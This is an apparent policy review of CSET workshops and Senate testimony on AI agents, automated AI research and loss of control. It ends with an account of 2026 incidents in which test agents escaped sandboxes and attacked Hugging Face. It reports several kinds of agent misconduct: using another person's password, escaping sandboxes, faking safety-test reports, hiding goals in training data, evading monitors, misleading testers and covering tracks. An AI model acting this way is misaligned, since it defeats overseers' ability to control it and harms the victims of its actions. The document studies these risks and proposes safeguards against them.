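- It makes its own plans and adapts them.
- It acts directly, without relying on a person to carry out its advice.

By this definition, a chatbot that advises a hacker is less agentic than a system that wins a staged hacking contest, which is less agentic than one that breaks into a real network. The sales agent had a simple goal, but it changed its plan and acted directly. Officials using this approach could ask how independent a system is without having to decide whether it is an agent.

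The usual way to build an agent in 2024 was to surround a language model with "scaffolding", software that turns the model's text into commands, such as clicking a button or running a program, and sends the results back to the model. The participants found agents' practical abilities poor. When they asked one agent to reserve a library book, it chose the wrong book at the wrong branch.

Toner and colleagues explained that mistakes accumulate over many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step task without error only about 37 percent of the time. Developers therefore try to make agents better at recovering from failures, which makes them more useful but can also make unauthorized workarounds more likely. The sales agent's login, for example, was a successful recovery from failure. Toner later gave a similar explanation on the radio for why persistent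 agents misbehave.

### The workshop's list of risks

The workshop report discusses seven concerns: accidents, misuse, responsibility for harm, privacy, dependence on agents, collusion between agents, and effects on jobs. It does not list loss of control separately. The closest concern is accidents, where Toner and colleagues warned that developers may be unable to guarantee what an agent does or explain why it went "off the rails". The sales agent would belong here, though "accident" suggests a malfunction, and the agent did its assigned task using a method nobody had approved.

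CSET's *Multimodality, Tool Use, and Autonomous Agents*, an earlier and shorter explainer, is more direct. It asks how people should monitor and protect against "out-of-control or power-seeking agents". This names the risk separately from misuse, but it is only half of the last of seven questions. The explainer also asks whether models should control financial, biological or chemical systems on their own, and whether human involvement would be enough oversight. It does not try to answer these questions.

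### Safeguards for the sales agent

Toner and colleagues considered safeguards in the model, in the software around it, and in the wider network of websites, banks and other services that agents use. They concentrated on the last two because training a model appeared to make bad behavior less frequent but not to rule out any particular action. A well-designed database, by contrast, can reject a command however badly the model was trained.

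The table applies some of the workshop's safeguards to the sales example. The last two columns are not from the report.

| Safeguard | How it could help | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | The database would refuse an agent that could not prove it had permission | The database must stop accepting a password as sufficient proof |
| Real-time monitoring | Software could flag the login and block it | The software needs to know what the assignment permits |
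| Human review | The agent would ask before using the password | Someone must decide in advance which steps require approval |
| Activity logs | Staff could find out afterward what happened | Logs do not prevent the login |
| Reversibility | Staff could change the password and delete the copied data | They cannot recall data that the agent has already sent elsewhere |
| Interruptibility | Staff could stop the agent partway through | They may not notice in time, and the agent must not interfere |

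Access control would be the best protection here, but its form matters. Toner and colleagues suggested that, at a minimum, agents could log in with a person's credentials and face the same restrictions as that person. The sales example went wrong in this way, and the logs would have attributed the agent's actions to the administrator. Their more secure option, public key infrastructure, would give each agent its own secret key to prove its identity. Finding somebody's password would then be useless, and the company could cancel one agent's key without locking out any employee.

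Interruptibility is the workshop idea most relevant to loss of control, and one of the few ideas in the explainers that concern about misuse alone would not justify. Toner and colleagues wanted users or providers to be able to halt an agent smoothly, for example by returning it to an earlier state. They were concerned with avoiding damage when an agent is stopped, not with agents that resist being stopped. To stop an agent that evades the command, engineers would need to place the off switch outside its reach and test it while the agent had a strong reason to continue, such as an unfinished task.

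Toner and colleagues also recommended testing agents together with the tools they use, because testing the model alone is not enough. A simulated office with locked databases could reveal how the sales agent behaves before it enters a real office. But this safeguard depends on the agent not recognizing the simulation, a limitation the report does not discuss.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. CSET described this as a way to improve their plans, and the workshop report recommended showing users an agent's reasons as well as its actions. The sales agent might write, "The database is locked, so I will use the password in the email." A person or monitoring program that read this in time could stop the login.

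However, the model also generates the written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the action. Feedback can make that reasoning less reliable. If a developer penalizes reasoning that mentions using someone else's password, the agent may learn to stop using the password or only to stop mentioning it, and reviewers would see cleaner reasoning either way. CSET's warning about work that merely seems good applies here too, although CSET did not extend it to written reasoning.

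Written reasoning is still worth reading, since an agent may openly describe a forbidden plan. Reasoning that mentions no such plan is much weaker evidence that the agent doesn't have one. The company should therefore rely more on the database's records, which show what the agent did whether or not it wrote down a reason. Developers could also keep reasoning out of the feedback they use for training, so that the agent has less incentive to learn to disguise it.

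### Who is responsible

If the stolen login caused harm, existing law might already provide a remedy. Toner and colleagues explained that a court could ask whether a person or company was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care. The answer often depends on whether it should have foreseen the harm. In 2024 a company might have said it could not have expected an agent to use somebody else's password. The incidents of 2026 weaken that defense.

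A court might also treat the agent like an employee and make the company liable for the agent's conduct. The paper's legal scholars disagreed about whether the comparison suits AI. They also noted that liability mostly compensates people after the harm, and works less well for purely financial losses than for injuries. It can still encourage prevention. Credit card providers built better security into their cards once they became liable for fraud. A company liable for its agents' logins would have a similar reason to fix its databases.

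The workshop did not settle whether an agent's user, its developer or a regulator should control it. Toner and colleagues wrote that the question deserved thorough study but was outside the report's scope. A company could answer part of it by naming an employee who may stop the agent at any time, before giving the agent any work.

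## CSET's workshops on frontier risk and automated AI research

Besides its workshop on agents, CSET held two expert meetings on where the most advanced AI systems were heading. The 2023 meeting covered frontier risk in general. The 2025 meeting covered automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. An agent that uses somebody else's password would be a bigger problem in this work than in finishing a sales report.

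### The 2023 roundtable

In July 2023 CSET and Google DeepMind hosted an online roundtable, one of a series DeepMind organized to gather views on AI. *Skating to Where the Puck is Going* (Toner, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presented the results later that year, and all ten participants signed it. PNNL's *Exploring Risks at the AI Research Frontier* (2023) lists their employers. Three worked for CSET and three for DeepMind. The others were Chris Painter of ARC Evals, the testing group that became METR; Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience; Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft; and Court Corley, chief AI scientist at PNNL, a US national laboratory.

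The participants broadly agreed that much more capable systems would follow within a few years. According to CSET, developers were already extending language models by letting them handle images and other data, giving them tools, improving their reasoning and planning, enlarging their memory, and connecting them with one another. The forecast has held up well. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 used tools and worked as a group.

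The participants also listed the dangerous abilities that companies had begun to test for, which included risks of both misuse and loss of control. Knowledge of chemical or nuclear weapons would mainly help someone with bad intentions. Autonomous replication, which they defined as a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new challenges, could let a model escape its operators' control. Skill at deceiving people or awareness of being tested could do the same. Two months later, Murdick told senators that there was still time to prepare for superintelligence. By then, CSET staff had already helped list specific abilities that officials could watch for.

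Workshop participants thought industry had too much responsibility for managing risk, and wanted governments to have enough expertise to design and run tests themselves. They suggested that governments could also require companies to report dangerous abilities, favor certified systems when buying AI, or reduce the liability of companies that disclose problems responsibly. CSET's *Summary of "Skating to Where the Puck is Going"* also recommends crisis plans for AI accidents and clear procedures for telling "empowered authorities" and other developers about an alarming discovery.

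The crisis plans are the part most useful against loss of control, since misuse is usually a matter for police and existing security agencies. PNNL reports that participants also considered a disclosure scheme modeled on the one for software flaws, but that nobody knew how to patch an AI system in the same way. A company that finds its model tends to deceive may therefore have to restrict or withdraw it, and in 2023 no American authority had the power to require this.

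### How AI companies use AI for research

In July 2025, CSET held a closed workshop devoted entirely to AI doing AI research, a subject that the summaries of the 2023 report do not mention. The workshop lasted a day and a half, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), published the following January, reports the findings.

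As early as 1964, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than people could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Toner and colleagues defined automation much more broadly, to include any use of AI that speeds up AI research. This definition lets analysts follow the trend from its early stages, but it also allows a company to truthfully say it is automating research when its programmers have only adopted a better editing tool.

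To describe what AI could take over, they divided AI research into two jobs. Research scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas deserve computing time. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments running, fix bugs and collect data. In 2025 AI helped mostly with engineering. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself.

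However, a study of experienced open-source programmers found that the AI tools of early 2025 slowed them down. Staff at frontier companies probably get more out of the tools because they know the models' weaknesses and can tailor new versions to their own work. Toner and colleagues also found that researchers often start using a new model before the public can.

### Less understanding and less time

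The workshop affirmed two concerns that an earlier group of experts had raised. The first is that people would understand and control less of AI research as it became more automated. Researchers already struggle to understand everything today's models produce. They would have more output to review, less of it would be in a form people can read, and competition would pressure them to work faster.

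Toner and colleagues addressed loss of control. Several participants emphasized that sophisticated systems might pursue misaligned goals. These goals could emerge by accident in training, or a malicious person could plant them. With people watching less closely, such systems could use automated research "toward their own goals". Toner and colleagues called this more speculative than the rest and did not describe how it might happen.

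*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways AI agents could cause harm while doing AI research. An agent that generates training data could hide dangerous knowledge or goals in it. An agent that runs safety experiments could falsify the results. An AI reviewer, of the kind Anthropic uses in Constitutional AI, could fail to report another model's bad behavior. An agent might also use computing time meant for experiments to copy itself elsewhere or to study how to defeat the software that monitors it.

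Evidence from the CSET workshop makes the third route more plausible, because companies now use language models at massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. Sabotage also need not involve an elaborate plan. A research agent that had learned to value finished reports, like the sales agent, could claim to have run a safety test it had skipped. If staff relied on that claim when they trained the next model, the skipped test would affect a whole generation of systems.

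The second concern is that faster progress would leave researchers, executives and officials less time to notice a new danger and respond. For example, a model might become useful for hacking or biological weapons before defenders had prepared. The gap between the models a company uses internally and those it sells could also widen, so outsiders would know less and companies would gain power over everyone else. Toner and colleagues warned of "major strategic surprise", in which research accelerates secretly inside companies and the public notices only when the resulting systems begin to act outside them.

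### Four models of progress

The participants often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues sorted these into four models:

- Explosion: AI does a growing share of the work, and each improvement speeds up the next. The gain in productivity might start at 20 percent and rise to ten, a hundred and a thousand times. Human involvement falls toward zero.
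- Fizzle: AI does a growing share of the work here too, but the same effort yields less and less improvement, so abilities level off fairly early.
- Amdahl's law: AI takes over some activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but not others, such as planning a research program. The remaining human work limits the overall pace.
- Expanding pie: as AI takes over old tasks, people find that further progress requires new ones that AI cannot yet do. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central.

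Amdahl's law comes from computer science and can be put into numbers. Suppose AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast as people do, and the rest takes as long as before. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose a project would take 100 days without AI. If AI does 80 days' worth of the work a hundred times faster, that part takes 0.8 days. The other 20 days are unchanged, so the project takes 20.8 days and runs 4.8 times as fast. If AI does 95 days' worth, the project takes 5.95 days and runs 16.8 times as fast.

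| Share of work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Speed-up if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80 percent | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95 percent | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99 percent | 50.3 | 100 |

With 80 percent of the work automated, a company would gain almost nothing by making its AI faster still. It would gain a great deal by automating more of the work, and the last few percentage points would be worth the most. This is why people who agree about today's tools can disagree widely about the future. In the explosion model, the automated share rises to 100 percent and the limit on overall speed disappears, while in Amdahl's model the share stops somewhere short of that.

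In the expanding pie model, new human work keeps arriving. If the project that is 95 percent automated needed ten more days of human work, it would take about 16 days instead of 6. The fizzle model concerns how much the models improve, which the formula doesn't measure, since it covers only how quickly the work gets done. A company might do 100 days of research in a day or two and find little left to discover by those methods.

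The formula also treats the human part as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. A company that lacks an expert to choose the best of fifty experiments could run all fifty if it had enough computing power, which the workshop listed as a separate possible bottleneck.

Human review would also reduce the speed-up. Suppose people checked all the automated work in the 95 percent case, and checking took a tenth as long as doing the work by hand. That would add 9.5 days and cut the speed-up from 16.8 to about 6.5, so a company could more than double its pace by skipping the review. As the rest of the work gets faster, review takes up a larger share of the total time. The workshop's worry about competitive pressure is therefore well founded even if full automation never arrives.

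### Why new evidence may not settle the dispute

Toner and colleagues expected both camps to be able to explain away whatever happened. In 2025, leading models were bad at operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame clumsy software and predict rapid improvement once developers fixed it.

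Evidence of progress can also be interpreted in two ways. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion would point to the growing share of tasks that AI can do. A skeptic would reply that those tasks are unusually easy to describe and check, so AI is only approaching the next bottleneck faster. If nobody has hit a bottleneck yet, there may be none, or it may lie further ahead.

Early data is weak evidence here. A company that moves from 50 to 80 percent automation should see its speed-up rise from about twofold to about fivefold, whether the remaining 20 percent will soon be automated or never will be. The most informative evidence concerns the hardest work. Toner and colleagues arranged research tasks as a ladder, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy, and warned that evidence about the top of the ladder may appear only shortly before full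 automation. Their partial solution was to track how quickly AI moves from one rung to the next.

The camps also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. Some participants thought a system able to do AI research would obviously be good at many other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of new data for each field, or would have to learn by trial and error in the physical world, as a chemist does. If the second group is right, the wider effects of automated research would be delayed, and governments could use that time to respond. The delay would help less with loss of control, because a system could disable its monitors or copy itself without expertise in other fields.

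Despite both difficulties, the two sides could still make progress on their dispute by writing down in advance what they expect to see by a certain date, so that neither could reinterpret the results later. People from both camps took a step in this direction when discussions at the workshop led to a joint article in November 2025 by Sayash Kapoor, Daniel Kokotajlo and others on the points where they agreed. Kapoor regards AI as a normal technology, while Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress.

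### The indicators and what appeared in 2026

The workshop proposed 14 indicators in three groups: general abilities of AI systems, tests of research skills, and signs of what companies do internally. Tests can give early warning because a model usually has an ability before a company relies on it, but test tasks are less messy than real work. Company data reflects that work, though it arrives later and companies may want to keep it secret. Participants marked the indicators that seemed especially valuable and those that seemed easy to collect.

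During 2026, the companies and METR published figures relevant to at least half of the list. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress (IFP) in August, collects many of them. Others come from Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, from that spring, and Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026).

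| Indicator | CSET's marking | Published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks that take people a long time | Valuable, easy to collect | METR's estimates kept rising until its tests could no longer measure the best models reliably |
| Completing "messy" tasks without clear instructions | Valuable | Anthropic reported rapid gains over eight months on its staff's open-ended problems |
| Tests of engineering and experiments | Easy to collect | OpenAI's best model solved 8 percent of a set of the company's own research bottlenecks |
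| Tests of new ideas | Neither | Anthropic's models achieved a 97 percent improvement on an open safety problem, against 23 percent for two human researchers |
| Size and difficulty of tasks given to AI | Valuable | Claude wrote 70 to 90 percent of the code for Anthropic's future models |
| Pace of AI progress | Valuable, easy to collect | Anthropic saw a faster trend, but Epoch AI did not |
| Researchers' impressions | Valuable, easy to collect | Ajeya Cotra of METR gave full automation a 10 percent chance by the end of the year |

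METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. IFP says this length doubles roughly every seven months, which is about the average since 2019. METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. The indicator that CSET considered valuable and easy to collect thus became hard to collect within months. A public funder could fix this by paying for longer tasks, which are expensive because skilled people have to do them first.

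The code figures show why CSET wanted more systematic data collection. Transformer's figure of 70 to 90 percent came from TIME and referred to code "written by Claude". At the workshop Fathom described, Anthropic said that 100 percent of its coding was done with Claude, up from 40 to 60 percent five months earlier. Both figures may be true, since a programmer can work with Claude and still write some of the lines. An official who read them as a trend might mistake a difference in wording for an acceleration.

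Amdahl's law also shows that AI can write a high share of code without speeding up research much. If coding is half of AI research and AI does 90 percent of the coding a hundred times faster than people, AI does 45 percent of all the work, but research as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. This could explain how Anthropic came to rely so heavily on Claude while Epoch AI, as of August, found no recent acceleration in general AI abilities. The 8 percent result is also consistent with this, because OpenAI built that test from problems that had held up its own staff.

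OpenAI's research tools were still improving despite that low score. In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Its next goal, a fully automated researcher by March 2028, falls in the upper part of CSET's ladder, for which the workshop knew of no existing benchmarks.

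METR has also produced a simple forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, according to IFP. If those tasks took up 99 percent of researchers' working time and AI did them a hundred times faster, research would go about 50 times faster. If researchers spent most of their time on the remaining 1 percent of tasks, the speed-up would be far smaller. Estimating it therefore requires knowing how much time the tasks take, as well as how many of them AI can do.

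### Transparency without firm recommendations

The workshop did not settle on strong policy recommendations, and Toner and colleagues instead described options. They gave most attention to transparency because nearly everything outsiders know comes from companies' voluntary and patchy releases. Companies may not bother to collect the data, consider it a commercial secret, or publish only what attracts investors. California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require some openness about frontier AI, but give the public little information about automated research.

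One option was to have companies disclose the key indicators, giving detailed figures to the government and a general account to the public. The U.S. government could start with its existing voluntary partnerships and, if those failed, use the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defense, or pass a new law. Another option was to protect whistleblowers, as Toner later urged the Senate to do.

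Participants with government experience objected that companies already shared information informally and willingly, and that mandatory reporting might lead them to let lawyers decide what to say. Requirements written into law could also become outdated. The objection deserves weight, since METR's best measure went out of date in months. But informal sharing helps only the officials who receive it, because the government's testing center has stopped publishing its safety reports. Informal sharing can also end whenever a company or an administration loses interest. A narrow duty to report a few figures, from a list an agency could revise, would leave the informal conversations mostly undisturbed.

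Toner and colleagues also wanted companies to manage the risks of models they use only internally, and officials to consider whether new rules should cover such models. The EU's AI Act may not apply to these models if a company runs them outside Europe. These proposals go beyond preventing misuse, since outsiders cannot easily misuse a model that a company never releases.

The remaining options suited CSET's usual readers better. If AI research is automated, companies with more chips could run more copies of their AI researchers, so export controls could slow rivals' automation. Intelligence agencies could look for signs of automated research abroad. Open models have tended to follow closely behind the best closed ones, but they might fall far behind systems that companies keep to themselves, and policies that assume a small gap could then fail.

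### Who wrote the report and what divided them

Only four of the 14 authors worked at CSET: Toner, Kendrea Beers, Colin Shea-Blymyer and Evelyn Yee. Three others came from groups that study severe AI risks: Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Peter Wildeford of IAPS and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Kathleen Fisher had run an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Stephanie Ballard worked at Microsoft and Saif Khan at IFP.

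Who attended affects how much weight to give the "broad consensus" that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should prepare now. People who accept an invitation to a workshop on automated AI research probably take the idea more seriously than most experts do. The consensus was also fairly easy to reach, because people can agree that an intelligence explosion is possible while thinking it very unlikely. The participants did not agree on how likely it is or how it ranks among other harms from AI.

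The workshop also included skeptics. Kapoor took part but did not help write the report. Steve Newman, one of the lead drafters, had argued in an essay that a project is more than a bundle of tasks, and the report cites him in support of the slower view. Participants also disagreed on whether companies should have to disclose the indicators and on what the public should see. In April, Toner advised the Senate that companies should disclose how much they use their own models to automate research, which went further than the workshop as a group had been willing to go.

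### The 2025 workshop on mitigations

The experts who had first raised the two concerns also met for two days. Their report, by Clymer and colleagues, was more specific about what companies should do. It defined two thresholds and what developers should have in place before reaching each one. Its 13 authors included researchers from Redwood Research, FAR AI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Fudan University and Tsinghua University, while the CSET meeting's aims included informing American policy.

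A company reaches the first when losing its AI agents would hurt its software research more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is roughly proportional to staff, this means AI has doubled the overall speed of research, which by Amdahl's law requires fast AI to do about half the work. By then, a developer should understand every detail of training and testing that matters for safety, and should be able to detect agents that misuse its computers. It should also be ready to restrict or shut down an agent that behaves suspiciously.

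The second threshold is much higher. With help from only a handful of people, AI agents would have to improve themselves or other systems within about a year to the point where they could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions. They would have to do this with less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training. By that point, companies should be promptly telling their governments about new catastrophic risks, including those from internal models, and should have security strong enough to stop spies and the AI systems themselves from extracting the software.

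Clymer and colleagues said companies might never cross the second threshold. They described both thresholds as aids to communication, "not triggers for action", which weakens them, because a company could reach the first without the safeguards and break no promise. The first is also hard to measure, because no company will lay off half its staff to test whether it has been reached. CSET's indicators could provide the missing measurements, and officials could ask for Clymer and colleagues' safeguards when the indicators rise. By their estimate, most of those safeguards need more than two years of preparation, so a government that waited for conclusive evidence from CSET's indicators would begin too late.

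### Who took up the findings

Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) drew on early access to the CSET report and accurately described its main concern, that officials depend too much on what companies choose to disclose. But the article presented this concern in a story about models that keep learning after their release. That is different from automating AI research, and either could happen without the other. CSET listed continuous learning only as one ability that would make high levels of automation more likely.

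Toner put it more bluntly to TIME, saying that rich companies' attempt to automate AI research deserved a "what the fuck" reaction, according to Transformer. Transformer also urged governments to demand more data from companies. CSET's *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (2026) notes another TIME article, from August, on whether researchers and officials can keep pace.

IFP published the most substantial response that same month, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to "pace" automated AI development. Khan was also a lead author of this report, so its use of CSET's findings partly continues his own work. IFP found good evidence that automation was advancing, weaker evidence on how much it would accelerate progress, and a plausible danger of loss of control if models improved faster than companies' monitoring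 did.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues answered a question that the CSET workshop had left open. They wanted Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, along with incident reports and whistleblower protections. They did not want the law to require companies to publish how far automation had progressed, and hoped that employees and industry bodies would persuade them to do so. Companies would therefore still choose whether to publish the most informative figures, an arrangement that CSET had found inadequate. Employees who want more disclosure are also in a weak position to get it from a company that fears its competitors.

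Bills in Congress came closer, though there is no sign that CSET's report inspired them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require regular confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use, and notice of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would cover internal models able to speed up or automate AI research "when unprompted". A company could argue that this clause excludes its research agents, the kind the workshop was about, because its staff tell them what to do.

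The nearest equivalent in CSIS's commentary on the summits is Frank's 2023 account of misalignment. CSIS traced the danger to models' growing abilities but did not consider who or what does the research that produces them. An official relying on this account would know to test a finished model for bad goals but would have no particular reason to ask whether another model had written its training data.

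Toner and colleagues' point about computing power also strengthens Allen's case for chip controls after DeepSeek. But it implies that the companies with the most chips, mostly American ones, would probably be the first to automate their research. If people lost control of that process, the United States would face the consequences first. Fist and colleagues therefore proposed lengthening the American lead to give the government more time to manage the risks.

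## Testimony on advanced AI and the response to the 2026 agent incidents

On September 17, 2024, ten months before CSET's workshop on automated AI research, Toner told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee what people inside the leading AI companies thought they were building. Senator Richard Blumenthal chaired the hearing. All four witnesses had worked for a large technology company or, like Toner, helped to oversee one. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, was working at Hugging Face, which AI agents attacked less than two years later after escaping from a test at OpenAI.

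### The gap between the companies and Washington

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) argued that insiders and the public differed most over artificial general intelligence (AGI). People in policy debates tended to see AGI as science fiction or a marketing ploy, while scientists and engineers at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies treated it as a serious goal. Many expected to reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some in as little as one to three. She did not think Congress had to settle what counts as AGI. Companies were spending billions of dollars on machines that could do a growing share of human work, and seemed to be making progress.

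Toner distinguished misuse from loss of control. At a minimum, she wrote, such AI would be a powerful tool that could do huge harm in the wrong hands. Many chief executives and respected experts also thought that people might be unable to control it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, for example, had put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent.

Some insiders feared human extinction, while others feared that people would gradually hand decisions to machines until they no longer controlled their own future. The gradual outcome would not require any AI system to disobey anyone, and an off switch would not help much because people would have chosen to leave the systems running.

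A year earlier, Murdick had told senators that there was still time to prepare. Toner, who testified in a personal capacity, said she did not know how long the country had or how hard advanced AI would be to control. She saw this uncertainty as a reason to prepare immediately, because companies were already building and selling systems that scientists did not understand.

Insiders' forecasts of AGI are not independent evidence, because people who expect AGI are more likely to join companies trying to build it, and executives who need investors have a reason to say it is close. Toner partly answered this objection by conceding that experts disagreed wildly and that nobody had a neutral way to decide who was right. Such disagreement is a good reason to monitor the companies closely but a weaker reason to impose costly restrictions on them, and most of her proposals were for closer monitoring.

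She also did not trust the companies to manage the danger alone. They had to raise huge sums and beat their rivals to market, she said, so at some of them the launch date determined how much safety work staff could do. When Blumenthal asked for examples, according to Hendrix's transcript, she said that Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. She also mentioned GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched the day before a rival event at Google, despite worries inside OpenAI that it could not fully carry out its safety commitments in time.

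Senator Josh Hawley read Toner a statement in which Altman assured the Senate that OpenAI tested its systems extensively before release. She replied that one could accurately describe the company that way, but the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Hawley then asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. She said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed, and that she had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right.

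### What Toner proposed and what became law

Toner recommended six basic measures that she expected to help with both present and future harms. She also wanted Congress to design stronger oversight that it could bring in as AI advanced. The table splits one of the six measures, transparency, into two parts because they have had different outcomes.

| Proposal in 2024 | Her reason | Law by late 2026 |
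|---|---|---|
| Make developers of high-stakes AI disclose their tests, risk management, internal use and incidents | Officials know far less than the companies | In part, through state laws such as California's and New York's |
| Write the federal duty to report advanced models into a statute | A statute would make an early reporting rule permanent | No, and Trump revoked the order behind the rule |
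| Fund research on measuring AI and making it safe | Poor understanding of models is at the root of many harms | No federal law found |
| Support independent audits, with federally licensed auditors | Lawmakers otherwise rely on companies' own claims | In part: Illinois requires outside evaluation |
| Protect whistleblowers | Existing law may not cover conduct that is dangerous but legal | In part: California protects some employees, but New York dropped its protection |
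| Bring more technical experts into government | Agencies need them to do their jobs, and hiring is slow | No federal law found |
| Clarify who is liable for harm | Companies would have a reason to take care | No general rule found |
| Prepare stronger oversight for more advanced AI | Congress may need to act quickly | No |

These laws do not show that Toner's testimony persuaded anyone. When she testified, Governor Newsom was already considering California's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. The European Union had already adopted its AI Act, which makes developers of the most powerful models test them and report serious incidents.

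Her list of what companies should disclose included how they use their models internally, which later laws gave little attention. California's SB 53 partly covers this by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

For stronger oversight, Toner pointed to "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to apply certain protections if a model reaches a certain level of danger. Her examples were the voluntary policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic has since weakened its promise to pause, which supports her argument that Congress should not leave such decisions to companies. But she did not say what level of danger should trigger action or who should have the power to stop a developer. Her six measures would help officials find out that a model was dangerous, but would not give anyone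 the authority to act.

### Where the other witnesses differed

William Saunders, who had researched how to control advanced AI at OpenAI, gave senators a more specific timeline. According to Hendrix, he told them there was at least a 10 percent chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years. He said AI systems that conduct cyberattacks on their own were one route to catastrophe, and warned that future systems might manipulate their supervisors or hide misbehavior until companies released them. Part of what he described happened within 22 months, in the 2026 agent incidents, although the harm was far from catastrophic and the agents misbehaved before release.

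David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, wanted the government to license and register AI systems and the companies that make them. When Senator John Kennedy asked what good a license would do, Harris compared AI developers to lawyers and doctors, who lose the right to practice if they break their profession's code. Toner proposed licenses for auditors but not for developers. She and Fist had called licensing premature in 2023, though she commended Blumenthal and Hawley on a legislative framework that included it.

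Harris also thought the date of AGI might not matter to Congress. At conferences, he had found that computer scientists who feared AI would eliminate humanity wanted nearly the same policies he wanted for deepfakes and biased algorithms. His view resembles Murdick's hope for common ground and has the same limit. Liability and registration apply to every kind of AI, but officials would still need a way to check whether a model conceals its behavior.

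Mitchell questioned the goal of human-level intelligence, saying she did not know what it would mean for an AI system. She suggested building models for particular tasks instead, because people could analyze and control them more easily. This could make loss of control less likely, as could the move toward smaller models that Frank of CSIS discussed in 2023, but the largest companies have built larger, more general models.

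Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether systems that can act carry different risks from systems that can only think, which was the question closest to the 2026 incidents. Toner said that agents were still basic but that researchers were optimistic. Her answer anticipated CSET's workshop report on agents, published soon afterward.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could hack. It ran them as agents inside sandboxes, test environments that should have no uncontrolled link to outside systems. OpenAI had removed the models' usual guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

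Between July 11 and 13 the agents escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack. IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* notes that OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until July 18 or 19. IAPS considers the attack the first known case in which an AI system, acting outside its developer's intentions, chose a target and carried out an entire attack by itself.

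More details came out on August 26, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had worked together through a message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had also missed a warning in late May, when it saw models escaping their sandbox and let the evaluation run.

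The attack meets the first condition for loss of control, since the agents acted against their developer's intentions. It meets the second condition only for a time. OpenAI could have stopped the agents if it had known what they were doing, but it didn't learn of the escape until at least five days after the attack ended. The victim stopped the attack without access to the models or the tests. A less capable victim might not have noticed it either.

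Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported similar incidents that summer. In the British tests, agents took unauthorized action against real projects or people in 10 of 122 runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer, who refused to accept it. The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is not a failure rate for ordinary products.

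In 2024 Toner mainly blamed competition between companies for weak safety work. The British institute has no commercial product or competitors, yet its agents also went outside their assignments. Commercial pressure may explain why OpenAI continued after the warning in May, but it cannot fully explain why agents behave this way.

### Toner on unreleased models

Toner published *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* on July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack (Toner, 2026). She wrote that AI developers had long expected such an incident and that the best scientists still did not know how to prevent one. She attributed the attack to reward hacking, in which an AI system reaches its goal in a way people did not intend, sometimes by cheating. Agents had already accessed and deleted off-limits data, renamed files to mislead testers, and covered their tracks.

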